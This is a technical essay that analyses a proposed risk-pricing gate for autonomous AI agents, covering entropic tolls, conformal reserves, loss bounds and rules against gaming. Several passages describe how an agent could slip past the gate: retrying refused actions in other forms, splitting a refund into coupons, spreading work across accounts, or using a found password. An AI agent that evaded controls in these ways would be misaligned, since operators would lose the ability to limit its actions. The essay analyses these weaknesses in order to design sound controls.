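The 10% chance of losing 1,350 has an average loss of 135. With $\gamma=0.001$, the exponential of the loss is $e^{1.35}$, or about 3.86, and the exponential of no loss is 1. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.86 = 1.286. The logarithm of that is 0.251, and dividing by 0.001 gives a price of about 251. With $\gamma=0.005$, the price is about 892. The price approaches the average loss of 135 as $\gamma$ shrinks and the full 1,350 as $\gamma$ grows.

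The measure also has a worst-case interpretation that makes $\gamma$ easier to judge. The price is the highest value, across all alternative sets of probabilities, of the expected loss minus a penalty for how far those probabilities stray from the original estimate. At $\gamma=0.001$, the worst alternative raises the chance of fraud from 10% to 30%. The expected loss is then 405, and subtracting a penalty of 154 leaves 251. At $\gamma=0.005$, the worst alternative raises the chance of fraud to 99%, so an operator who chooses this value in effect treats a one-in-ten loss of this size as nearly certain.

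The entropic measure is time-consistent because averaging exponentials in two stages gives the same result as averaging them all at once. With $\gamma=0.1$, the measure at the start is 6.2 for the data-moving plan X and 4.2 for Y. In state A, it is 10 for X and 6.9 for Y, so the plans rank the same way at both dates.

*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a theorem that seems to leave almost no alternative to this choice. Among convex measures that depend only on the distribution of the final loss and meet a mild technical condition, the entropic measure with a constant $\gamma$ is the only time-consistent one. An operator who raised $\gamma$ during a run, perhaps after a scare, would lose the theorem's assurance that earlier and later prices are consistent.

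Beiglböck and colleagues show that the restriction already holds with two periods but disappears if the price may depend on when people learn about the loss. For example, four equally likely losses of 12, 6, 6 and 0 can be priced by working backwards with expected shortfall at the 25% level, which is the average of the worst 75% of outcomes. If the first stage separates {12, 6} from {6, 0}, the price is 8. If it separates {12, 0} from {6, 6}, the price is about 7.3. The entropic measure gives the same price in both cases.

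It isn't obvious that an agent's toll should ignore this difference. Early news of a problem gives the operator time to act, but the assumed later policy already reflects that benefit, so counting it again in the risk measure might be a mistake. Chen's proofs require only that the risk measure be convex and time-consistent, so a contract could use a different measure with both properties.

A more practical difficulty is that one value of $\gamma$ suits only one size of loss. With $\gamma=0.001$, the earlier action with one chance in 1,000 of destroying data worth 1,000,000 has an entropic price of about 993,000. This is nearly a thousand times the expected loss and, for most budgets, amounts to a ban. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.000001 reduces the price to about 1,700, but it also reduces the price of the invoice to 135, which includes no noticeable allowance for risk. A firm whose agents handle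 both refunds and databases would probably need several values of $\gamma$, and tolls would then not be comparable across different parts of the firm.

Some losses have no finite entropic price. Insurers often model large claims with heavy-tailed distributions such as the lognormal or the Pareto, for which the average of $e^{\gamma L}$ is infinite for every positive $\gamma$. Chen's definitions allow such losses, but the proof that the toll is bounded covers only losses with an upper limit. Nagaraj and Lee face the same problem and get a finite answer only by cutting off the largest losses, which they interpret as taking the most dangerous actions away from the agent.

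A contract could cap the loss instead, like the limit in an insurance policy. The cap then largely determines the price. With $\gamma=0.005$ and one chance in 1,000 of reaching the cap, a cap of 10,000 gives a price of about 8,600, and a cap of 20,000 gives about 18,600. The price excludes any damage above the cap, though that damage can still occur.

### From an estimated toll to a reserve

The gate never knows the true distributions, so it adds a margin for error. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen writes the reserve as

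$$\bar c_t=\tilde c_t+q_t,$$

where $\tilde c_t$ is the estimated toll and $q_t$ is the *calibration margin*.

One way to set the margin is *conformal prediction*. Given 99 past cases with both an estimate and a known outcome, the method calculates how far each outcome exceeded its estimate and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the new case is statistically interchangeable with the old ones, the chance that its error exceeds the 95th is at most 5%. If the 95th error is 400 and the estimated toll is 230, the reserve is 630. Reducing the 5% to 0.25% requires at least 399 past cases. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to the gate may stop producing comparable cases, which matters for the guarantee on total loss.

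Chen's papers differ on what the reserve has to cover. In the foundations paper, it has to cover the true toll, which is 230 for the invoice. In *Insuring Every Action*, it has to cover, with a stated probability, the extra loss that the action actually causes. Ignoring late fees, that loss is either zero or 1,350. The reserve has to be the full 1,350 to cover the loss with 95% probability, but it can be zero at 90%. This is a value-at-risk test, so it can ignore a large loss if the loss is rare enough. An estimated toll above zero would still put something in the reserve, even when the test doesn't require it.

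The margins in the database experiments in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) appear to be large. Wrongly deleting a table causes a loss of 1,350, and the reserve for deleting it is about 6,359. The paper reports an average reserve of about 7,131 across several models, roughly five times the loss. An entropic price cannot exceed the largest possible loss, so if 1,350 is the largest possible loss in these experiments, at least 5,000 of the 6,359 must come from something other than the risk measure.

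Reserves for refunds also vary with the contract. A $500 refund needs a reserve of 675, more than the refund itself, under the formula in the stress tests of *Insuring Every Action*, but 250 under the formula in the later paper's worked example.

When an agent's request is unclear, the gate takes the highest reserve among up to five plausible readings. In an example from Chen's later paper, a garbled request could be a $400 refund, with a reserve of 200, or an email containing a $400 invoice, with a reserve of 400, so the gate sets aside 400.

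The gate deducts the reserve from the budget before the action runs, so two agents that share a budget cannot both spend the same part of it. The deduction is valid only for the conditions at the time of the quote, so if someone changes the relevant data before the action runs, the gate has to price the action again or use the safe default.

The gate does not refund the reserve even if the action causes no loss. Chen calls the unused part *runoff* and records it to help set later prices. A refund could be premature, because a deleted table may look harmless until an accountant needs it at the end of the quarter. Refunds would also allow more actions, each with its own chance of exceeding its reserve.

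Neither point rules out refunds altogether. Suppose the final loss is 100 against a reserve of 300. Returning the other 200 keeps total losses within the original budget, provided every reserve is large enough and the error calculation allows for the extra actions. Insurers do something similar when they close a claim for less than they reserved and release the difference.

### The premium for irreversible actions

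Chen gives special treatment to permissions that can cause lasting damage. The theory applies to an action if three conditions hold in at least one plausible model of the world:

- The action never causes a smaller loss than its safe default, and with some positive probability it causes a loss larger by at least a fixed amount.
- No later policy can remove that whole difference.
- The risk measure gives a higher value when the difference is present.

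Chen then defines two quantities, one for the action and one for the whole set $U$ of actions that the agent may take:

$$\Delta(a)=\sup_{M}\Big[\rho^M\big(L^{do(a)}\big)-\rho^M\big(L^{do(a^0)}\big)\Big]_+,\qquad K(U)=\sup_{M}\,\sup_{a\in U}\,\rho^M\big(L^{do(a)}\big).$$

The action's premium, $\Delta$, is its toll under the least favourable world model $M$, or zero if that toll is negative. The capital, $K$, is the largest risk of any permitted action under any model. Chen proves that the premium is positive whenever the conditions hold, and that capital rises only if the new action is riskier than every action already permitted.

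Suppose an agent is already allowed to delete records, which has a risk of 6,000. Its operator now lets it issue refunds as well. Refunds have a risk of 900 and their safe default has a risk of 50, so the premium is 850, but capital stays at 6,000. If the operator then adds wire transfers with a risk of 9,000, capital rises to 9,000.

The premium is less distinctive than its name suggests, because its formula contains no surcharge for irreversibility and the proof that it is positive follows almost directly from the conditions. Xu and colleagues account for irreversibility more directly by multiplying each action's score by it. The result about capital is more informative, but $K$ is based on the largest risk rather than the sum of the risks. It can therefore understate the loss from a run that deletes records, issues refunds and sends a wire transfer, unless the assumed later policy already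 includes the other actions.

### How far the word "reserve" fits

An insurer's loss reserve covers past claims as a group, and Solvency II sets it at the average plus a risk margin. The agent's reserve is meant to cover each action separately with high probability. The difference becomes large when there are many actions.

Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 1,350. The expected total loss is 13,500, and the total has a 99.5% chance of being no more than 24,300. The entropic prices at $\gamma=0.001$ add up to about 25,100, which is close to that figure and about the size an insurer would expect. But reserves that each cover their own invoice with 95% probability add up to 135,000, because summing them makes no allowance for how rarely independent losses all happen together.

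Two practices outside insurance are closer to what the gate does. A clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers of derivatives, requires traders to deposit *initial margin*. The deposit is meant to cover, typically with a probability of 99% or more, what the clearing house could lose while closing a position after the trader defaults. Like the agent's reserve, it is a cautious amount set aside for a loss that may never occur, and a trader who can't provide it can't keep the position.

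Software teams use *error budgets*. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a team that uses up those minutes typically pauses new releases. An error budget is only a counter, and it drops after failures occur, whereas the gate deducts its reserve in advance.

| | Loss reserve | Agent reserve | Initial margin | Error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
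| Covers | Unpaid claims from past events | One proposed action | A trader's open positions | Failures during a period |
| Size | Central estimate | Cautious upper bound | Cautious upper bound | Permitted amount of failure |
| Money behind it | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Unused amount | Released | Recorded but not refunded | Returned | Usually expires |
| When it runs out | The insurer draws on capital | The gate refuses priced actions | The trader must add money or reduce positions | The team pauses releases |

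The agent reserve may be a counter too. The gate in *Insuring Every Action* subtracts numbers from a ledger, whether or not anyone has deposited money. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts*, Chen has the operator pay the tolls and a separate premium in advance. Paying a customer for a loss requires a funded escrow or an insurer, and a ledger entry doesn't provide either.

Nagaraj and Lee object more broadly that capital has no equivalent for agents. Capital works because money can offset any monetary loss, but there is no agreed way to measure leaked records, a mistaken payment and a breach of regulations against each other. This objection counts against calling the budget "reserve capital", and against any toll that puts all three harms on one scale. It is weaker against the gate, which limits harm by stopping actions. For irreversible harm, however, Nagaraj and Lee recommend making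 the dangerous action unavailable to the agent, and in their model, monitoring or intervening while the agent runs cannot replace that step. Chen's gate falls short of their recommendation because it leaves the action available whenever the budget is large enough.

Life insurance is Chen's best defence, and fits Chen's description of actuarial practice much better than the reserve for last year's car accidents does. Life insurers calculate reserves policy by policy for deaths that have not happened yet, have traditionally used cautious assumptions, and update the reserves recursively each year. Actuaries also know the entropic formula as the *exponential premium principle*, a standard way of pricing a risk. Insurers commonly limit how much exposure an underwriter may take on, so each new policy uses up part of a fixed allowance, much as an action uses up part of the agent's budget.

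This defence supports pricing each action in advance, charging extra for uncertainty and limiting the total, but it does not justify the size of the reserves. If a customer with one year of life cover worth 100,000 has a 0.2% chance of dying that year, the expected cost is 200. A cautious insurer might assume a 0.25% chance and reserve 250. It would not reserve 100,000 for every customer, let alone the 470,000 that would match Chen's ratio of reserve to loss for a deleted table. Chen's own guarantee on total loss has to justify reserves that large.

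## The bound on total loss and what its proof requires

Chen's *pathwise coverage bound* is a guarantee on the total loss over a whole run of an agent. If two conditions hold and the gate follows its budget rule, the run's total loss stays within the initial budget with a probability the operator chooses, such as 95%. The proof takes only a few lines, but meeting its conditions is much harder.

The *one-step condition* concerns single actions. Let $L_s$ be the extra loss that the priced action at step $s$ causes compared with its safe default, $\bar c_s$ its reserve, and $H_s$ everything known just before the action runs. The reserve has to cover the loss except with some small probability $\alpha_s$:

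$$P(L_s\le\bar c_s\mid H_s)\ge 1-\alpha_s.$$

The other condition is that these small probabilities add up to no more than $\alpha$, the error probability the operator permits for the whole run. Dividing $\alpha$ among the actions is called *alpha-spending*. Chen divides it equally in the main experiments, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 actions, each action is allowed an error probability of 0.0005. An operator could instead assign more of it to early or late actions, but Chen has not reported how this would change the results.

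The proof has four steps:

1. Call a step a failure if its action runs and the loss exceeds the reserve. By the one-step condition, step $s$ fails with probability at most $\alpha_s$.
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the *union bound*. The chance of any failure during the run is therefore at most $\sum_s\alpha_s\le\alpha$.
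3. If no step fails, every loss is within its own reserve, so at any point in the run the losses so far add up to no more than the reserves so far.
4. The gate runs an action only if its reserve fits the remaining budget, and then subtracts it. The remaining budget never falls below zero, so all the reserves together come to at most the initial budget $B_0$.

Together these give

$$P\Big(\text{for all }t\le T:\ \sum_{s\le t}L_s\le\sum_{s\le t}\bar c_s\le B_0\Big)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

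where $T$ is the number of steps, and a refused action counts as zero in both sums.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 and three actions have reserves of 400, 700 and 900. If no step fails, the total loss is at most 1,100 when the operator stops the agent after two actions, and at most 2,000 when the agent finishes. The bound is "pathwise" in this sense.

The proof doesn't assume that losses are independent. As long as each reserve meets the one-step condition, the union bound holds even if one faulty update can make many actions fail together. This is an advantage over much of the arithmetic insurers use for pooled risks.

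The drawback of this generality is that the proof never uses a surplus on one action to cover a shortfall on another. The 100 invoices from the previous section therefore need a budget of 135,000. That is also the most that could be lost on them, so an operator with that budget would not need a proof.

### A bound on tolls is not a bound on losses

Chen's foundations paper proves another guarantee for the same gate. It assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reserve the gate calculates is at least as large as the action's true toll. Under the budget rule, the positive tolls of all executed actions then add up to no more than the initial budget, also with probability at least $1-\delta$.

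A toll is a price for risk, and the resulting loss can be far larger than the toll. If drafting a payment carried no risk, the toll for paying an invoice would equal its entropic price of 251, but a fraudulent invoice would still cost 1,350. Suppose an agent with a budget of 2,510 pays ten invoices at this toll. The tolls add up to exactly 2,510, so the guarantee on tolls holds with certainty. But two fraudulent invoices cost 2,700, so if frauds are independent, there is a 26% chance that losses exceed the budget.

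An operator deciding how much money to set aside needs the bound on losses, because the bound on tolls only limits how much risk the operator has accepted, as measured by the contract's own prices.

Neither guarantee shows that an agent does better with the gate than without it. Chen calls the bound on tolls "a reserve accounting guarantee, not a welfare theorem", and writes that any claim of better outcomes requires experiments or further assumptions. The foundations paper gives three reasons. Depending on how the agent's reward relates to risk, a charge may push the agent towards something worse. If the priced action has no safer substitute, the agent may just stop. And charges that make sense for each step may not improve the whole run. For example, an agent that lacks the budget for one bulk correction to a database might work around the error by adding hundreds of records that incur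 no charge, leaving the data in a worse state.

### How many past cases a reserve requires

Chen suggests using conformal prediction to obtain a reserve that errs only once in 2,000 actions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. The usual version, *split conformal prediction*, uses one part of the past cases to build an estimator and the other part to measure its errors. With $n$ cases in the second part, the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, and the margin is the error in position $(1-\alpha_s)(n+1)$, rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the estimator is poor, but the reserves will then be large.

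The method works because of an assumption called *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence as exchangeable if rearranging it in any order leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ errors. With 1,999 past cases and one new case, the chance that the new error is the largest is 1 in 2,000, or exactly 0.0005. With fewer past cases, even the largest past error is not a safe enough margin, and the method gives an infinite one. The minimum is therefore $n=1/\alpha_s-1$:

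| Priced actions in the run | Error allowed per action | Comparable past cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 199 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 1,999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 19,999 |

These figures are for $\alpha = 5\%$. With the minimum number of cases, the margin is the largest error on record, so one unusual case can raise every reserve. Using the second-largest error at the same level would require 3,999 cases.

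The same past cases can be used for every step of the run, because the union bound holds even if the failures are related. But the cases have to be comparable, and conformal prediction only guarantees an average error rate over all of them. If one action in 1,000 deletes a table, the reserve could be too small for half of all deletions while the overall error rate remained at 0.0005.

Chen's one-step condition rules this out because it has to hold given the history, which includes the kind of action. The union bound needs the condition to hold only on average, so the bound on total loss would still be valid, but it would fail in the runs where the operator most wanted it to hold. Angelopoulos and Bates describe variants that calibrate each group of cases separately. For the four of Chen's classes that carry a toll, this would take 4 × 1,999 = 7,996 cases, while Chen's largest experiment has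 360 recorded runs.

### When the agent reacts to the gate

An agent that reacts to the gate generally breaks exchangeability, as Chen acknowledges.

Suppose an agent can delete some data in ten equivalent ways, each of which requires a reserve of 1,000. The remaining budget is 500, but the gate's estimator has an independent 1% chance of mistakenly setting each reserve at 300. An agent that makes one proposal and stops if refused has a 1% chance of approval. An agent that keeps trying the other ways has a 9.6% chance, and any approval leaves the reserve too small. The agent may do this without intending to exploit the estimator's errors. In Chen's live tests, three language models made on average between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced proposals after their first refusal, depending on the model and the task.

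A partial remedy is to spend alpha on every priced proposal, including the refused ones. Ten proposals at 1% each use up 10%, which covers the 9.6%. This fails if the agent learns which forms of request tend to get low reserves, because the reserves for its later proposals then fall short more than 1% of the time.

Statisticians have studied the general problem as *feedback covariate shift*, in which past results influence the policy that produces the next data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that using conformal sets to choose a policy "nullifies coverage guarantees". Its method starts from a policy already known to be safe. It reweights each past case by how much more likely the new policy is to take that action, adds an allowance for the worst case, and limits how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. This controls the expected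 loss if losses have an upper limit, the environment doesn't change and the operator knows how likely each policy is to take each action. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to control risk with high probability instead of on average, but its guarantee holds only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so it is of little help for an agent that takes 100 actions.

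Work on controllers for physical systems takes a more direct approach. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update violates exchangeability. To compensate, it enlarges the margin by the largest increase in error that the update could cause, as does *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). If the old margin is 400 and the update can add at most 150 to the error, the new margin is 550. Engineers may be able to calculate such a limit for a machine whose dynamics they understand, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate one for a new version of a language model.

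Another approach is to drop exchangeability altogether. *Adaptive conformal inference*, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the error level after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is a step size (not the caution setting of the entropic measure), and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the reserve was too small and 0 otherwise. A failure lowers the error level and so raises later reserves, while each success lowers them slightly. The method makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it works even if the agent reacts to the gate. Over $T$ cases, the share of failures differs from the target by at most

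$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005 and a target of 0.0005, the bound on the difference between the actual share of errors and the target is about 2.01 after 100 actions. Two shares can never differ by more than 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take about 402,000 actions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a later method that also bounds errors over shorter periods, but it still bounds only their average.

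A guarantee that holds on average is enough for some gates. *Green SARC* (2026) describes one that limits the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents. A fixed margin calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, against a target of 90%, so the gate rejected work needlessly. The adaptive method brought coverage back to 90.0%. An average is enough here because computing costs are known soon after the work is done and one overrun matters little. It is not enough for an action such as deleting a database table, because the loss may take months to appear and, as *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) points out, a good average does not undo an incident that has already occurred.

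Averages can also be easy to misread. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that operate phones. A model scores the risk of each tap or swipe, and conformal calibration sets the score above which the agent has to stop. The gate met its target in the paper's tests. *CORA* explains a setting of 1% as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate rejects. If the gate rejects half, a rate of 5% could mean that 10% of the actions that run are harmful. The guarantee also counts a wrong payment of $10 the same as one of $10,000.

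### A reserve of zero against a $10 million loss

For example, an agent might take 100 actions, each with an independent 0.0004 chance of causing a $10 million loss and otherwise harmless. The operator permits a total error of 5%, split equally across the actions, so each reserve may fail with probability at most 0.0005. A reserve of zero meets this one-step condition because it fails only when the loss occurs, which has probability 0.0004.

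The agent can therefore take all 100 actions with a budget of zero. The chance of at least one disaster is $1-0.9996^{100}$, or about 3.9%, which is within the permitted 5%. The pathwise coverage bound holds because the total loss stays within the budget of zero with a probability of about 96%. The expected loss is 100 × 0.0004 × $10 million = $400,000.

Nothing in the bound limits the loss when it fails. The one-step condition has the same blind spot as value at risk.

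More data would make matters worse by making a zero margin more likely. With 1,999 past cases, the conformal margin is the largest error on record. If the estimator always predicts no loss, the margin is $10 million when the record contains a disaster and zero when it doesn't, which has a 45% chance of happening. With 19,999 cases and the same permitted error, the margin is the tenth-largest error, so it is zero unless the record contains at least ten disasters. The expected number is about eight, and the chance of a zero margin rises to about 72%. As the record grows, the margin settles at zero, because a zero margin satisfies the one-step condition.

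Chen's scheme can guard against these actions because the reserve is an estimated toll plus a margin. If the safe default carries no risk, the entropic toll for one of them is about $9.99 million at $\gamma=0.001$, so the gate would block it on almost any budget. But this protection comes entirely from the risk model, not the proof, and it requires the estimate to include the possibility of disaster. An estimator that simulated the action 1,000 times would generate no disasters about 67% of the time, and would then put the toll at zero.

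The operator could also permit less error. Solvency II applies its 99.5% level to an insurer's total loss for the year. If these 100 actions were an insurer's whole business, the 3.9% chance of disaster would far exceed 0.5%, and the insurer would have to hold about $10 million. An agent's operator who set $\alpha$ at 0.5% would allow each action an error of 0.00005 and would also need the full reserve. An error that small requires 19,999 past cases, and a disaster with a probability of 0.00004 would still require no reserve.

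A better repair is to cap the loss from any one action at some amount $M$. A failure at step $s$ then exceeds its reserve by at most $M$, which adds at most $\alpha_sM$ to the expected loss. Over the whole run,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total loss}]\le B_0+\alpha M.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $500,000, not far above the true $400,000. The cap has to limit the loss itself, as a bank's limit on transfers does, and not just what an insurer will pay.

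### What the deployment has to guarantee

The proof also depends on facts about the agent's surroundings that no calculation can supply.

The proof requires every damaging action to pass through the gate. An agent that finds a forgotten password can bypass the gate, and Chen excludes stolen credentials and hidden channels from the scheme's scope. Within that scope, Chen keeps all credentials away from the model. The gate issues a signed permit for one specific action, and the program that carries out actions accepts only such permits. This is sensible engineering, but it protects only systems that the agent cannot reach by another route. The bound also excludes losses from actions to which the taxonomy assigns a reserve of zero, unless that reserve meets the one-step condition.

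A model that often sends badly formed requests can have a clean record without being any safer, because an action that never runs causes no loss. In one of Chen's tests, about 36% of the requests from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid, so the gate never priced the intended actions. Such failures do not affect the bound.

Someone also has to measure each loss and attribute it to an action. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup and a week later overwrites the live database, destroying data worth 90,000. Either action alone would have been harmless. Chen compares each action with its safe default given the history, which attributes the whole 90,000 to the overwrite because the backup was already gone. The reserve for the overwrite then has to reflect the missing backup. Other losses, such as damage to a firm's reputation, have no agreed amount. A contract can list the losses that count and set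 a deadline for discovering them, as insurance policies do, but the bound then covers only those losses.

Nobody has shown that the one-step condition holds for Chen's reserves, and Chen leaves a test of it on held-out cases to a later version of the software. For that test to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.0005, an operator would need about 5,990 new cases with no failures. Some actions need no statistics, however. If the most a refund can lose is 500, a reserve of 500 never fails and uses none of the permitted error. If 90 of the 100 actions are of this kind, the other ten can share the whole 5%, and the calibration set shrinks from 1,999 cases to 199.

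Finally, the number of steps has to be fixed in advance. If an agent with an allowance of 0.0005 per action takes 300 actions instead of 100, the permitted error grows from 5% to 15%. The operator can prevent this by refusing all priced actions after the hundredth. Another option is to shrink the allowance at each step, for example with $\alpha_s=6\alpha/(\pi^2s^2)$, which adds up to $\alpha$ over infinitely many steps. Khosravi and Huo use a schedule of this kind to divide their permitted error among successive phases of a deployment. Under the formula above, with $\alpha$ at 5%, the number of past cases needed rises from 32 for the first action to about 329,000 for the hundredth.

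Starting again with a new budget has a similar drawback. An operator who starts a new run every day, each with a permitted error of 5%, may see losses exceed the day's budget about 18 times a year.

### How insurers bound the chance of ruin

Insurance mathematics has its own guarantee about cumulative losses, and it is quite different from Chen's. In the *Cramér-Lundberg model*, developed in the early twentieth century, an insurer starts with capital $u$, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. Ruin occurs if its capital ever falls below zero. Lundberg's inequality states that

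$$P(\text{ruin at any time})\le e^{-Ru},$$

where the number $R$ depends on the claims and the premium. In a simple version with one premium $p$ and one random claim $X$ per period, $R$ is the positive solution of $\mathbb{E}[e^{R(X-p)}]=1$.

If the insurer charges exactly the entropic price for a given $\gamma$, this equation gives $R=\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.001$, an insurer that charges the entropic price of 251 per invoice and starts with capital of 3,000 therefore has a chance of ruin of at most $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, however many independent invoices it covers. For 100 invoices, the premiums and capital add up to about 28,100. Chen's union bound required 135,000 for the same invoices at the same 5%.

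*Ville's inequality* extends this to an agent whose actions depend on one another. If a gambler starts with 1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games, the chance that the gambler ever has 20 is at most 1 in 20. More generally, as Khosravi and Huo state it, if a quantity never goes below zero, starts at no more than 1 on average and is never expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$.

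To apply this to a gate, suppose that each reserve is at least the entropic price of the action's extra loss, given the history. The quantity

$$M_t=\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s\le t}(L_s-\bar c_s)\Big)$$

then starts at 1 and is never expected to grow. Ville's inequality gives

$$P\Big(\text{for some }t:\ \sum_{s\le t}L_s\ge\sum_{s\le t}\bar c_s+\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\le\alpha.$$

At $\gamma=0.001$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the extra term is about 3,000. An operator who held this amount once, on top of the reserve budget, would have a 95% guarantee for a run of any length. The guarantee would not require the losses to be independent or the 5% error probability to be divided among the steps.

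This bound uses the surplus on harmless actions to cover the harmful ones, which is why pooling works for insurers. It also requires the operator to know more, namely the entropic price of each loss or at least an upper limit on it. Conformal prediction doesn't provide such a limit, because it shows only how often a loss exceeds a given amount. If losses are heavy-tailed and have no cap, the entropic price is infinite and the bound cannot be used, though Chen's union bound still applies.

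The gate also has an advantage over an insurer. An insurer that has sold a year's cover has to keep paying claims even when its capital is nearly gone, and premiums below the expected claims will eventually ruin it. The agent's budget receives no income, but when it runs out, the gate blocks further priced actions, so the exposure stops growing.

Ville's inequality has already proved useful for supervising language models. Khosravi and Huo's main example is a hospital assistant that learns from new cases every week, where no more than 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check. For each of several confidence thresholds, their method keeps a running score of the evidence that answers above the threshold are safe enough, and it releases answers only once the score is high enough. With high probability, the share of released answers that fail stays below 5% plus a term that shrinks as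 the hospital releases more answers. This bound assumes that the model's reliability doesn't drift too fast. In tests that included 10,300 rounds with models that were still learning, their method was the only one of ten that kept to its bound in every setting and still released answers.

The method depends on getting an immediate yes-or-no result for every released answer and on counting every failure equally. An agent's losses vary in size and may take months to appear. Capping the loss from each action would make the variation in size manageable, but the gate would still have to approve many actions before the losses from earlier ones were known.

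## Splitting, relabelling and misreporting to lower the charge

A reserve limits losses only if the same activity needs the same reserve however someone presents it. If a contract charges nothing for refunds of up to $50, a $500 refund uses up part of the budget but ten $50 refunds do not, even though the firm pays out $500 either way.

Insurers have a similar problem with deductibles. With a deductible of 500 per accident, the van insurer pays nothing for five scrapes of 400 each but 1,500 for one accident costing 2,000. The policyholder would therefore like to report the scrapes as one accident. The policy has to define what counts as one accident, just as an agent's contract has to define which actions are counted together.

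### Adding up exposure within a boundary

Chen counts actions together when they fall within the same *underwriting boundary*, which might cover one company, one rolling period, one category of action and one currency. The gate keeps a running total of exposure for each boundary, such as the dollars refunded so far, and updates it before pricing the next action.

The contract sets a formula $\Phi$ that gives the total charge for any level of exposure. The formula starts at zero and never falls as exposure grows. If an action raises exposure from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$, its charge is the increase in the total:

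$$\lambda_t=\Phi(E_{t+1})-\Phi(E_t).$$

When the gate adds up the charges for a whole run, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda_t=[\Phi(E_1)-\Phi(E_0)]+[\Phi(E_2)-\Phi(E_1)]+\dots=\Phi(E_T)-\Phi(E_0).$$

By Chen's *no-splitting theorem*, dividing an action into smaller ones cannot lower the total charge. The charges for the smaller actions form a telescoping sum, so their total depends only on where exposure starts and ends.

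For example, suppose the charge is 1.5 times the amount by which total refunds exceed 50. Successive refunds of 100, 250 and 150 then add 75, 375 and 225 to the charge. The total is 675, the same as for a single refund of 500.

The cancellation works for any formula, even a bad one, so the theorem does not show that the charge matches the risk. Whether it does depends on the earlier assumption that only the running total and outside circumstances matter. Opening a new session or relabelling an action must not reset those circumstances, and Chen warns that naive boundaries fail this condition by default.

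A rolling period also leaves a gap, because the running total falls when an old refund drops out of the period, and the sum no longer telescopes. With a 30-day period, an agent that issues a $50 coupon every 31 days is never charged. A longer period would catch more of this, but customers' ordinary refunds would also count against them for longer.

### One refund or ten coupons

Chen tested splitting with the same formula and a budget of 500. A $500 refund needs a reserve of 1.5 × 450 = 675, so the gate refuses it. Ten $50 coupons need no reserve if the gate assesses each one separately, so the whole $500 goes out. Chen's remedy is to add up all payments by one merchant to one customer within a rolling period, which restores the reserve of 675.

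Adding up still lets the agent issue some of the coupons. The first needs no reserve and each later one needs 75, so the budget of 500 covers six more, and the agent issues $350 in coupons before the gate refuses the eighth. Chen therefore has the gate calculate the reserve for the whole bundle before it allows any part. The bundle needs 675, which is more than the budget, so the gate refuses all ten coupons.

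The partial release stays within the budget, because a single $350 refund would need 450 and the gate would allow it. Approving the bundle as a whole matters more when carrying out half a plan is worse than doing nothing, for example when an agent moves only half of a customer's records. Whole-bundle approval also requires the gate to receive the full bundle in advance, so an agent that asks for one coupon at a time, without announcing the rest, would still get seven.

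Because this boundary covers a single customer, one person with ten accounts could still collect ten free coupons. The contract could instead add up everything the merchant pays out across all customers, but then a shop that sent a $50 coupon to each of 100 customers would need a reserve of 7,425.

Disguised commands create a similar gap, so the gate has to base the charge on what an action does, not what it is called. Chen added these rules after stress tests exposed the gaps, and has so far tried them only on prepared cases.

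### Accounts under common control

In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts* (June 2026), Chen asks how an *operator*, the company that deploys the agent, might lower its bill. The contract already prevents the operator from splitting an action within a boundary or choosing the safe default after seeing the price. Chen adds rules against spreading actions over several boundaries, using a model whose requests the gate cannot read, and declaring one model while running another.

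In Chen's example of spreading, an operator pays nothing on the first $100 of refunds from each account and half of any amount above that. An operator with $1,000 of refunds spreads them evenly over ten accounts or sessions and pays nothing. Under *aggregate settlement*, the insurer adds up exposure across all boundaries under the same control and applies one formula to the sum. Chen's formula charges half the total, so the operator pays $500 however it divides the refunds.

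This formula also removes the free allowance, so an honest operator that makes one $100 refund now pays $50 instead of nothing. Chen's own conditions do not require this. A single $100 allowance shared by all the accounts would also meet them, and the operator would pay $450 however it divided the refunds.

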